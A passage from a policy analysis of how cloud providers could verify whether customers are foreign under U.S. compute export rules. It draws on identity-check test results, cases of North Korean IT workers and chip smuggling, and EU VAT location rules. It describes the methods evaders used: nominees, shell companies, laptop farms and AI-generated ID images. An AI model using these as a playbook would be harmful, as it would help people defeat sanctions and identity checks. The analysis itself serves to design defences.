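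FinCEN no longer requires the company to report its owner. The Treasury has said it will delete U.S. persons' details from FinCEN's database, but this owner isn't a U.S. person, so his details may still be there if the company reported in 2024. The cloud provider can't search the database. Tax filings may also identify him, but they are confidential. The company's bank probably knows who he is but has no duty to tell a cloud provider. Commercial databases take much of their information from public registers and from companies themselves, so they may contain nothing more.

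That leaves the company's own papers, such as a shareholder list or operating agreement. These should name the owner, and the provider can ask for that person's passport and run the remote check. But the company supplies the papers, and the provider has no official record to compare them with. If the company submitted an agreement naming a fictional owner in Texas, the provider could catch the lie only by asking for that owner's documents.

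The Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company may be easier to trace because Irish companies list their shareholders in public annual returns. A search could lead directly to the parent. A provider can therefore have more trouble finding the owner of an American company than the owner of a European one, although the duty is supposed to spare American customers.

### How often forged documents pass

*Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, distinguishes tampered documents from counterfeits. A tampered document is a genuine one whose photograph or text someone has changed. A counterfeit is an imitation that never came from the issuing authority.

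In 2025, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems on genuine Maryland and California identity documents and on fakes that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. Five accepted too many fakes to meet DHS's threshold, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of fakes.

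Microblink, which says it was the only vendor to meet all the thresholds, reports that its system accepted 0.88 percent of fakes and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents. The threshold was 10 percent, the same as NIST's limit, so most of the systems tested would have failed the federal guideline. A provider's choice of vendor could change the number of forgeries accepted more than tenfold.

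These figures are most relevant to foreign customers who pretend to be American, since they would need a fake U.S. document. They are of little use for judging how well the systems handle an Indonesian identity card or a Nigerian passport, the kinds of documents that providers would have to check under a foreign-only duty.

Generative AI has made forgery cheaper. In February 2024, the news site 404 Media bought a computer-generated image of an identity card for $15 and used another from the same seller to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. NIST is particularly concerned about injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a fabricated image or video into the system in place of the camera's output. Live capture and liveness tests make this harder, but NIST doesn't consider them sufficient and also requires providers to look for virtual cameras and traces of manipulation.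 The DHS laboratory's fakes are a poor basis for estimating how often injected images succeed, and published error rates for those attacks are hard to find.

A provider can avoid much of this problem by reading the passport's chip. An image generator can copy the look of a passport, but it can't produce the government's digital signature stored on the chip.

### How well face checks work

Face matching is more reliable than document inspection. In the same DHS program, 10 of 16 systems met all the thresholds for matching a selfie to a document, and 5 met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

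In an earlier round, 63 percent of systems rejected more than 99.99 percent of random impostors, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Impostors who matched their target's demographic characteristics succeeded ten times as often, which would be about one in 1,000 for a system that accepts one random impostor in 10,000. That rate is still low, but an attacker with several stolen passports would pick one whose photograph looked like him.

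DHS tested 6 active liveness systems, which ask the user to perform an action such as turning their head, and 12 passive ones, which need no action. Only one passive system met the threshold for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system missed 1.7 percent of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of real users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of real users.

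None of these tests would catch the Texan who uses a real passport to open an account for somebody abroad.

### Honest customers who fail

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government login service Login.gov, tested five commercial identity verification products on 3,991 people. In preliminary results from 2024, the best product rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users and the next best 14.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective if you pick the right*. One product rejected more than half, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

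These rates are much higher than the best results for individual steps in the DHS tests, probably in part because a customer must pass every step. At a rate of 10.5 percent, a provider would wrongly reject about 1,050 of every 10,000 honest foreign customers it checked.

Some products failed more often for some demographic groups than for others. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), which presents the GSA results, found that two products treated all the demographic groups equally within the margin of error. A third wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. Another product did better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for others. In the earlier DHS round, the error rate of active liveness tests also differed by age, at 9 percent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent for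 those 46 and older.

NIST says a biometric system may perform at most 25 percent worse for any group than for the whole population. If a system wrongly rejects 0.6 percent of the whole population, it may wrongly reject no more than 0.75 percent of any group. NIST also recommends that services offer trained staff who can help people without the usual documents. A cloud provider would need something similar, since the 2024 proposal requires a means of redress.

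The results may not hold for customers abroad. A provider with customers in Lagos and Jakarta would have to test its vendor on those customers' faces, documents and phones.

### What a check costs

Automated checks are cheap. Stripe has advertised checks of a document and selfie for $1.50 and lookups of a U.S. identification number for 50 cents. Delaware charges $10 for an online report of a company's status and $20 for a fuller one. Neither report names the company's owners.

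Staff time costs more. The Department of Commerce estimated about 20 minutes per new account for collecting and verifying a customer's information. At $118 an hour, including overhead, that comes to about $39. If 10.5 percent of customers failed the automated check and each needed a 20-minute review, the average cost would be:

$1.50 + (0.105 × $39) ≈ $5.60 per customer

The cost of a check is trivial when the customer is a company renting hundreds of GPUs, but it roughly equals a month's revenue from a customer with one of the cheapest virtual servers. A company with four foreign owners would need at least four checks on people, plus time to establish who the owners are.

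The department assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. That may be right for a small reseller, but it looks far too low for the largest cloud providers. Their total costs would therefore be higher, although they could automate more of the work.

### Credentials that disclose one fact

A passport scan gives the provider the customer's name, birth date, photograph and document number, though the provider may only need to know whether the customer is a citizen. Some digital credentials let the customer disclose only part of this information.

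A mobile driver's license is a digital license on a phone. The issuing state computes a short code (a hash) from each item of information and a random number, then signs the full list of hashes. To prove one item, the phone sends that item and its random number. The provider recomputes the hash and checks that it appears on the signed list. The provider learns nothing about the other items, because it can't practically recover them from their hashes.

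The international standard for mobile driver's licenses has an optional field for nationality, but a state that doesn't record citizenship has nothing reliable to put there. Most mobile licenses, like plastic ones, would therefore not reliably show whether the holder is a citizen.

Passports offer a better starting point. A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The customer's phone reads the passport's chip and produces a proof that the data carries a valid government signature and that the nationality field is "USA." The provider checks the proof but never receives the customer's name or passport number. Projects such as ZKPassport and Self have built apps that work this way.

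The proof shows that the passport data is genuine, but the person holding the phone may not be the passport's owner. NIST points out that electronic passports, unlike some digital wallets, have no built-in PIN or fingerprint unlock, and it requires another check, such as a face match. An app could run that match on the phone and report only the result, but then the provider would have to trust the app and the phone.

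No existing credential attests that someone is a "U.S. person" as the 2024 proposal defines it. The State Department could attest citizenship, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services could attest permanent residence. If both agencies issued credentials, a customer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are a citizen or a permanent resident without revealing which. But the definition also covers anyone located in the United States, and neither agency could attest a customer's current location. Login.gov already has more than 100 million users who could receive a credential, but the identity checks that NIST describes don't normally establish citizenship. Banks hold signed tax forms on which customers declare that they are U.S. persons, but the tax definition differs from the proposal's.

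A company would need a credential covering its place of organization and all its beneficial owners. Delaware could sign a statement that the company exists under its law, but it couldn't vouch for the owners. FinCEN is deleting much of the data a federal agency would have needed to vouch for them.

The proposal's wording may be another obstacle. It requires diligence to ascertain the "true identity" of people who claim to be U.S. persons, and a credential designed to hide the customer's name may not satisfy that requirement. The department asked for comments on privacy-protecting ways to verify identity, so a final rule could allow such credentials, but it would have to accept proof of a customer's status in place of proof of who the customer is.

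## Foreign customers who sign up through a U.S. nominee

A nominee is a person or company that opens an account in its own name for someone else, such as a Texan who signs up for a user abroad. The Texan's details are all genuine, and if the user abroad works through a computer in the Texan's house, the internet connection is genuine too.

Better identity checks do little to detect a foreign customer who signs up through a U.S. nominee. They may expose a customer who uses a VPN or a forged license, because that evidence is false, but the nominee's evidence is genuine. If the provider examines the nominee's passport more carefully, it becomes more certain that the nominee is a U.S. citizen but learns nothing about who will use the machines.

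### Who acts as a nominee

Some nominees are individuals who lend their identity for money or as a favor, and they may not know whom they are helping. The data security company Rubrik (2026) cites a researcher who has tracked people helping North Korean workers in this way. He estimates that roughly half do not know whom they are working for, though that is one person's impression.

Using a stolen identity is slightly different from using a nominee, because the American hasn't agreed to it. The details are real but the person presenting them is an impostor, so comparing their face with the photo on the identity document may catch the fraud. That check won't catch a willing nominee, whose face matches the document.

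A shell company is a legal entity with no real business. If an American agrees to be named as its owner, the company can answer the provider's question about beneficial owners with that person's name and genuine passport, and the provider is unlikely to find anything in the state register that contradicts the answer.

A genuine reseller has real staff and customers, and reselling is usually legal. Under the 2024 proposal, a U.S. reseller would have to determine which of its own customers are foreign, and its provider would depend on how well it did so.

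### How North Korean workers passed employers' checks

No American seems to have been publicly prosecuted for opening a cloud account as a nominee, so the best evidence on U.S. nominees comes from criminal cases about remote jobs. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to take such jobs under other people's names, in breach of sanctions. Like cloud providers, the employers had to work out who was really behind a U.S. identity, and many of them collected more evidence than a cloud provider does.

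Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her Arizona home, hosting computers that employers had sent to people they thought lived in the United States. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 U.S. businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Agents seized more than 90 laptops from the house. Notes on the machines listed the employer and identity for each one.

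Working from Kyiv, Oleksandr Didenko supplied identities to customers. He managed as many as 871 of them, and his customers used them to get jobs at 40 U.S. companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, FBI agent David Booth describes a business with a website, a finance manager and a technical manager. Some of the identities were stolen. Others belonged to people who had posed with their identity document and a dated, handwritten sign, for the kind of photograph that online platforms often require. Booth infers that these people probably knew what they were doing.

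In March 2023, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland showed his own driver's license and U.S. passport in an online interview for a job that required U.S. citizenship. A man in China then did the work, on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* reports that at least 13 companies paid Vong more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024.

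Three other men, one of them an active-duty soldier, let overseas workers use their names, and the workers passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. Two of the men took the drug tests themselves, the Justice Department reported when they pleaded guilty. A cloud provider is unlikely to require checks this demanding.

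Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey created shell companies, with names such as Hopana Tech LLC, to make remote IT workers look like staff of legitimate U.S. businesses. Their scheme used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and it earned North Korea more than $5 million. The shell companies had no employees or operations, but their financial accounts received millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

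### How the schemes came to light

Identity checks caught some of the impostors. In February 2024 one employer found that an applicant's driver's license and Social Security card were false. But Booth lists six employers that, between January 2 and March 13, submitted the same stolen identity to E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether someone may work in the United States. Someone using that identity also passed another company's background check. E-Verify compares a worker's details with government records, but it can't compare the photograph on a license with the state's copy.

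The victim, a U.S. citizen born in Pennsylvania, saw several signs of the identity theft, including a laptop from a company the victim had never worked for. The victim then warned the employer whose background check had missed the impostor, and the employer ended the impostor's job.

Another lead came from a tip in September 2023, when a cybersecurity firm heard that someone had updated a former contractor's LinkedIn page from an IP address associated with a North Korean espionage group. The firm found that the contractor had used proxies, VPNs and remote-control software. It then looked for the same habits among its other workers and identified eight more former contractors. Investigators matched two of them, and the original contractor, to computers in Chapman's house.

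Documents and payments also left traces. Didenko's business opened three accounts with one payment company in the name of the same Texas-born man, each with a Ukrainian passport. Two of the passports had different photographs but identical signatures. Accounts in China linked to one of Didenko's customers sent him 148 payments, totaling $23,773. The payment company could have seen all of this evidence, none of which was visible to an employer.

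The schemes also exposed each other. One customer lost patience with Didenko's laptop hosting and had him forward a laptop to Chapman. In March 2024, someone using Didenko's name and contact details wrote to a tip line about North Korean programmers.

Much of this evidence means little to anyone who sees only one account. Nisos, a firm that investigates such schemes, gained access to a laptop farm and found about 40 devices on its network. The farm was actively using 20 of them. Each laptop represented a fake employee at a different company, so each employer saw one worker on one American connection. According to Fox News, investigators in Chapman's case noticed that dozens of remote hires had given the same Arizona address.

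### How Chinese buyers used U.S. companies

Most of the documented cases with Chinese users concern chips, not cloud accounts. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two U.S. citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), the group found customers in China and placed orders through two U.S. companies, one of which was Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company owned by two of the defendants.

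U.S. Attorney Gregory Kehoe said that Janford did no real estate business and asked why a realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand (Fox 13, *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*). Those are allegations, but any seller could have asked the same question, because the order didn't fit the business.

In a separate case, Alan Hao Hsu of Houston and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to Fox 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The chip sellers were dealing with an American company, but Hao Global's bank could see where the money came from.

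Some intermediaries are real businesses. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two California companies with Chinese parents, one of which changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A check of only the place of registration would classify a Chinese-owned company registered in the United States as American. The ownership diligence in the November 2026 rule is meant to go further.

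The closest cloud example involves a Chinese intermediary. Reuters reported in August 2024, citing public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, bought through a company called Yunda Technology. Export rules did not prohibit this. A foreign-only check could have classified Yunda as foreign and verified it correctly without identifying the university.

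### What a cloud provider could notice

| What exposed the nominee | Example | When a cloud provider could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| An order that doesn't fit the business | A realty company buying AI chips | At sign-up, if it asks what the company does |
| A photograph of the wrong person | A stranger's picture on a license with stolen details | At sign-up, if it can obtain the issuer's photograph. This doesn't work on a willing nominee. |
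| A shared address, device or card | Dozens of hires at one Arizona address | When a second account appears, and only among its own customers |
| Money from abroad | Transfers from China to Hao Global | At payment, if the foreign party pays directly. If the nominee pays, only the nominee's bank may see the source. |
| Access patterns | Contractors using proxies and remote-control software | After the account opens |
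| A complaint from the victim | A laptop delivered to the victim's home | Later, and only if the identity is stolen |
| Informants and seized messages | Didenko's spreadsheet of identities | Only if an investigator or informant contacts the provider |

A willing nominee with a clean record and a modest order would show none of this at sign-up. Cloud providers also lack a clue that employers had, because they don't ship anything. Employers had to send laptops to an address, and deliveries helped reveal both the victim's home and the laptop farms.

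A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and when someone administers the account. Suppose a nominee in Texas says the account is for a bakery's website, but it soon runs 64 GPUs day and night, and all the administrative work takes place during office hours in Shanghai. This isn't proof that the user is foreign, because the bakery's owner could be working on an AI project at night, but it is a good reason to ask who is using the account. By then, however, the user has already had the computing.

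### Whether needing a nominee deters evasion

Supporters of identity verification can reply that it helps even if it doesn't stop every nominee. If a foreign user must find an American to front the account, evasion costs more and is hard to repeat many times, and there is someone to prosecute. There seems to be no study of how many people identity checks deter, so the evidence is indirect.

**Cost.** The North Korean cases show what some helpers earned. The $176,850 judgment against Chapman equaled what she had charged the workers, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* gives figures for two more helpers, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince. The last column of the table shows the helpers' pay as a share of the scheme's proceeds.

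| Case | Proceeds | Pay to U.S. helpers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| Wang and Wang | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, for six people | 14% |
| The soldier and two others | $1.28 million | $59,347 | 5% |
| Knoot | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% |
| Prince | More than $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% |

Fox News reports much higher fees for Chapman, $800,000 or more, but even that would be only about 5 percent. In all five cases the workers could easily afford their helpers.

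Didenko's prices were low as well. He charged one customer $250 for a payment account in a chosen name, and $200 in advance plus $200 a month to host a laptop in Virginia. A year of both would cost about $2,850. That is nearly 50 times the price of a $5-a-month server, so needing a nominee could discourage a lot of petty abuse. But it is negligible for a company that wants 758 H100s, the approximate threshold in the November rule, because those chips would cost about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A nominee for an order that size would surely want more than Didenko's hosts received, but the company could easily pay it.

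In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (2026). The gap is evidence that restrictions raise costs, though these restrictions apply to hardware, which someone has to move physically. It also shows that Chinese buyers will pay millions of dollars extra for access.

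Chinese companies' reasons to use intermediaries are probably getting stronger. Nvidia has told data center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Some chip sellers now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese company that used to rent openly may now find it useful to rent through a nominee.

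Some evidence suggests that checks push evaders toward more expensive methods. Rubrik reports that as employers got better at detecting the workers' usual patterns, recruiters turned to real Americans, one of whom collected $1,000 a month for the use of his LinkedIn account. Didenko had charged $80 a month for a freelance account in a Ukrainian name. The higher price fits this pattern, although the two services aren't quite comparable.

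Judges have sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison, Chapman to 102, Zhenxing Wang to 92 and Didenko to 60. Knoot and Prince, the seventh and eighth U.S. laptop hosts sentenced within five months, each received 18 months. These sentences give Americans more reason to refuse an offer of easy money.

The people giving the orders are harder to reach. Eight other defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026. Punishment can also be slow and light. The soldier and his two co-defendants stopped in November 2022 but weren't sentenced until March 2026. The soldier got a year in prison and the others got three years' probation, according to The Record's *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*. CyberScoop still describes the scheme as widespread despite the prosecutions. Prosecution may still deter some people, since nobody knows how many more helpers there would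 have been without it. But it can't deter people who don't realize they are part of the scheme, and if the identity is stolen, the name on the account leads investigators to a victim.

It is also less clear what crime a cloud nominee would commit. The employers paid wages to someone they hadn't agreed to hire, whereas a cloud provider may be paid in full. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that wire fraud doesn't require an intent to cause financial loss. That helps prosecutors, but they would still need to show a material lie, and there may not be one if the provider never asked whether the account was for someone else.

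A broker can supply many nominees, as Didenko's 871 identities show. Whether that is enough depends on what the foreign user wants to do. A hacker may need only one server, and so only one nominee.

Training a large model through individual nominees would be much harder. If the provider limited each individual to one server with eight H100s, reaching the November threshold would take about 95 people. Their servers would also have to exchange data constantly to train a single model, and the provider could probably see that traffic on its own network.

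A company could order all 95 servers under one name. Front companies have handled purchases of that size and larger, including Hao Global's $160 million in chips. The owner of a California technology company is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. So for large amounts of computing, a little-known American company is a greater risk to a provider than an individual like the Texan. The company's order is also big enough to justify asking for its financial accounts, the names of its other customers and the source of its money before the provider switches on the machines.

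## Combining the signals into a decision

By the end of sign-up, a cloud provider may hold a declaration, a card number, a billing address and an IP address, and these may conflict. The provider needs a written procedure for each case. The 2024 proposal would leave each provider to design its own.

### What providers hold and what customers can falsify

In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed the data that providers hold and how easily customers can falsify it. They drew on conversations and on the privacy policies of six companies, from AWS and Microsoft to smaller GPU clouds such as Lambda Labs. The first three columns below summarize their findings. The last column describes what each kind of data contributes to deciding whether a customer is foreign.

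| Data | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can customers falsify it? | Use in deciding who is foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information, such as name, billing address, card and IP addresses | Yes | Much of it | The main evidence |
| Billing-related technical data, such as the hardware ordered and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all | None directly, but it shows how much computing is at stake |
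| Data on groups of machines, such as power use and the traffic between them | Yes | Partly, by changing how their software runs, probably at a cost in speed | Very little |
| Data on single machines, such as how busy the chips are | Some providers did | Partly, in the same way | Very little |
| The customer's own code and data | No | Providers can't normally inspect it | None |

Data about a customer's identity are the easiest to falsify. A customer can enter a false address or use a VPN, but can hardly hide how many GPUs they rent, because the billing system records the number. A provider can use billing records to limit how much computing it gives to customers it knows little about, although the records don't show nationality.

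Providers also collect time zones and device languages. A time zone that doesn't fit the customer's stated address is a fair reason to ask the customer about it. Language is a worse signal, because millions of Americans speak Spanish or Chinese at home, and a provider that relied on it would single them out for checks.

The table describes practice in 2024, and no newer survey seems to have replaced it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats billing records and hardware data as the most readily available way to monitor computing. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider thorough identity checks on chip buyers an established method of medium effectiveness. They give a low rating to comparing a buyer's stated use with its line of business.

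### The procedure

The following procedure applies the proposal's U.S.-person test. It starts with the evidence that is easiest to collect and requires documents only if that evidence is missing or contradictory, or suggests the customer is foreign.

1. Every customer answers factual questions about citizenship, residence, location, ownership and who else will use the account. If the answers make the customer foreign, or a relevant answer is blank, the provider goes straight to identity verification.
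2. If the answers make the customer a U.S. person, the provider compares them with the signals it receives anyway, such as the card's issuing country, the address match and the country of the IP address.
3. If everything fits, the provider opens the account without verifying the customer's identity. If a signal is foreign, missing or contradictory, it begins a step-up check.
4. The step-up check starts with a question about the contradiction. If the answer doesn't resolve it, the provider asks for proof of whatever makes the customer a U.S. person, such as a passport for a citizen or ownership papers for a company.
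5. If the doubt remains, the provider treats the customer as foreign and verifies their identity. If that fails too, it refuses or closes the account.
6. The provider repeats the comparison when something changes, such as the card, the owners, the country of login or the amount of computing.

The provider doesn't let a majority of American signals cancel a foreign one, because missing a foreign customer is a more serious error than mistaking an American for a foreigner. An American payment card also doesn't outweigh a customer's statement that she is foreign, since hardly anyone gains by making that claim falsely.

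A provider can decide in advance that some signals are too weak to trigger a check on their own. For example, it might ignore a VPN if the card and address are American. That would spare many Americans who use VPNs for privacy, but a foreign customer with a borrowed U.S. card could also avoid the check.

A data center applying the November 2026 rule would need to change the procedure to ask first where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and to give ownership records much more weight than payment cards and IP addresses. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to covered customers from the rest.

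### What the customer may do in the meantime

The proposal would have providers verify foreign customers before opening an account, but it also allows restricted or closely monitored use while verification is pending. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification succeeds.

A provider could make new customers wait for an automated document check, which usually takes minutes, so most would lose little time. But suspending an existing customer's account might take an online shop offline over a changed payment card. A better interim rule for existing customers is to keep their current machines running but refuse requests for more until they resolve the contradiction.

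A provider that gives unverified customers access can limit how much computing they get. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers deny unverified users any computing above a regulatory threshold. A limit of one small server would stop someone from training a large model, but a hacker may need only one, so the provider would also have to restrict what the server can do, perhaps by blocking outgoing email and limiting connections to other machines.

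Accounts that start small can grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to total each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. For the November rule, a warning at one quarter of the threshold would come at 3,000,000 TPP, or about 189 H100s. But TPP measures speed, so the provider would have to count chips in use at the same time instead of chip-hours.

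*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that a customer rejected by one provider can split its computing among several others, each of which might see only a small account.

### How European sellers locate their customers

Companies that sell digital services to consumers in the European Union already combine signals to determine each customer's country, because they normally charge that country's value-added tax (VAT). The VAT rules cover services that support a website, so they probably apply to some cloud providers that rent servers to European consumers.

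The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011), as amended to April 2025, sets out the method. Unless a more specific rule applies, Article 24b lets the seller presume that a consumer lives where "two items of non-contradictory evidence" indicate. Article 24f lists evidence that counts:

- the billing address;
- the IP address or another form of geolocation;
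- bank details, such as the location of the account or the billing address the bank holds;
- the country code of the customer's SIM card;
- the location of the landline through which the customer receives the service;
- other commercially relevant information.

Suppose a customer connects from France but gives a German billing address and pays from a German bank account. As the rule is worded, the address and bank account appear to be enough to place the customer in Germany. Under Article 23, the seller also verifies the customer's statements through normal commercial measures, such as identity or payment checks.

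Small sellers have a lighter burden:

| Seller's yearly sales | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | None for this purpose, because the seller may charge its own country's VAT |
| Above €10,000 and up to €100,000 | One item, if it comes from someone other than the seller or the customer |
| Above €100,000 | Two items that don't contradict each other |

The lower limit comes from Article 59c of the EU's VAT Directive. It covers certain digital services and goods sold to consumers in other member states, and only sellers based in a single member state can use it, according to VATupdate's *Demistifying New E-Commerce VAT Rules in the EU* (2021). VATupdate's *EU VAT Thresholds and Multi-Country Storage* (2026) confirms that it still applies in 2026. The upper limit covers sales of services that would otherwise need two items of evidence. Sellers must stay within each limit in both the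 current and the previous calendar year.

The upper limit dates from the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2459* (2017), which describes finding two items of evidence as "extremely burdensome" in some circumstances, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. A small seller needs only one item, but it must come from a third party, such as a bank. That item may be better evidence than a larger seller's two, because a customer can supply a false billing address and a matching VPN connection without anyone else's help.

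Sellers that follow the rule have considerable protection if they are wrong. Under Article 24d, a tax authority may overturn the presumption where there are signs of misuse or abuse by the seller. The 2024 proposal offers cloud providers no comparable protection if they misclassify a customer. The department asked about safe harbors, meaning practices that would protect a company from liability, but only as a possible basis for exemptions.

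VAT law can tolerate mistakes about a customer's location because each one is small. If a seller places a French customer in Germany and charges 19 percent VAT on a €20 server, Germany gains €3.80 and France loses the €4 it would have collected at 20 percent. Another seller's opposite mistake may offset that loss, and few consumers would disguise their location to save 20 cents. But under a security rule, checking an American unnecessarily doesn't make up for missing a hacker, and the customers who gain most from an error are trying to cause one.

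VAT law also fixes the customer's location when the tax becomes chargeable, and later changes don't count unless there is abuse. The November rule does cover later changes, which matters because a cloud account can pass to a user abroad the day after it opens.

Letting small providers ask for less proof would be risky in a security rule, because evaders could choose the smallest providers. A cloud rule could instead require more proof from customers who want more computing.

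The VAT rules for business customers may be more useful for the headquarters test. Article 10 places a business where it carries out its central administration. If the evidence conflicts, the place where managers make the essential decisions takes precedence, and a postal address alone isn't enough. A data center could ask the company that claims to have moved from Hangzhou to Singapore where it carries out its central administration and where its managers make those decisions.

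### A worked example

The figures in this example are assumptions. A provider has 600,000 domestic customers, 400,000 honest foreign customers and 100 evaders, meaning foreign customers who pretend to be American. Five percent of the domestic customers show a foreign signal. Two percent of the honest foreign customers look domestic, perhaps because they misread a question and pay with a U.S. card. Ninety of the evaders also look domestic.

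Checked: 30,000 domestic + 392,000 honest foreign + 10 evaders = 422,010

Unchecked: 570,000 domestic + 8,000 honest foreign + 90 evaders = 578,090

The procedure spares more than half the customers a check. About 1 in 6,400 unchecked accounts belongs to an evader, compared with 1 in 10,000 among all customers and 1 in 42,000 among those checked. Evaders are most common in the unchecked group because most of them took care to look American, while most honest foreign customers didn't.

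The provider also misses 8,000 honest foreign customers, nearly 90 times the number of evaders it misses. A regulator that judged the provider by its total missed foreign customers would mostly be counting people who pose no danger.

The 5 percent figure depends on what counts as a foreign signal. The next table changes it and leaves the other assumptions alone.

| Domestic customers flagged | Accounts checked | Accounts unchecked | Unchecked accounts per evader | Domestic share of checks |
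|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 398,010 | 602,090 | 6,690 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 422,010 | 578,090 | 6,423 | 7% |
| 10% | 452,010 | 548,090 | 6,090 | 13% |
| 20% | 512,010 | 488,090 | 5,423 | 23% |
| 50% | 692,010 | 308,090 | 3,423 | 43% |

Going from 5 to 20 percent adds 90,000 checks on Americans without flagging any more evaders. The number of unchecked accounts per evader falls only because there are fewer unchecked accounts.

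In practice, a stricter rule would probably flag more evaders too. Suppose the provider starts treating every VPN as suspicious, which raises the share of domestic customers flagged from 5 to 10 percent and catches the attention of no one else except 20 of the 90 evaders it previously missed. That takes 30,020 extra checks, or about 1,500 per additional evader flagged. At the $5.60 average estimated earlier, the checks cost about $168,000, or $8,400 per evader. That is a lot to pay to find a spammer but very little to prevent an attack on a power company. Some of the 20 would also pass the check, so the cost per evader caught would be higher.

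### Why adding signals helps less than it seems

Adding signals would reduce the number of missed evaders substantially if the signals failed independently. If each signal alone misses 60 of 100 evaders, two together would miss 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6), and four would miss about 13.

But a nominee supplies an American name, card, address and internet connection all at once. Suppose 50 of the 100 evaders use nominees and look American on every signal. The other 50 each have a 20 percent chance of getting past any one signal, independently of the other signals. Each signal alone still misses 60 evaders (50 + 0.2 × 50), but no combination of signals catches the 50 who use nominees.

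| Signals used | Evaders missed if signals fail independently | Evaders missed if half use nominees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 22 | 50 |
| 4 | 13 | 50 |

In this example, the second signal helps a little, and the third and fourth do almost nothing. A provider that tested each signal separately wouldn't discover this, because each signal's own error rate is the same in both columns.

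Each added signal also flags more honest customers. If four signals each wrongly flag 3 percent of domestic customers, independently, and any one of them triggers a check, then 11.5 percent of domestic customers will be checked (1 − 0.97⁴). Requiring two foreign signals would cut that to about 0.5 percent, but an evader could then show one foreign signal without being checked. It also wouldn't help the American in Berlin, whose card, address and connection are all German.

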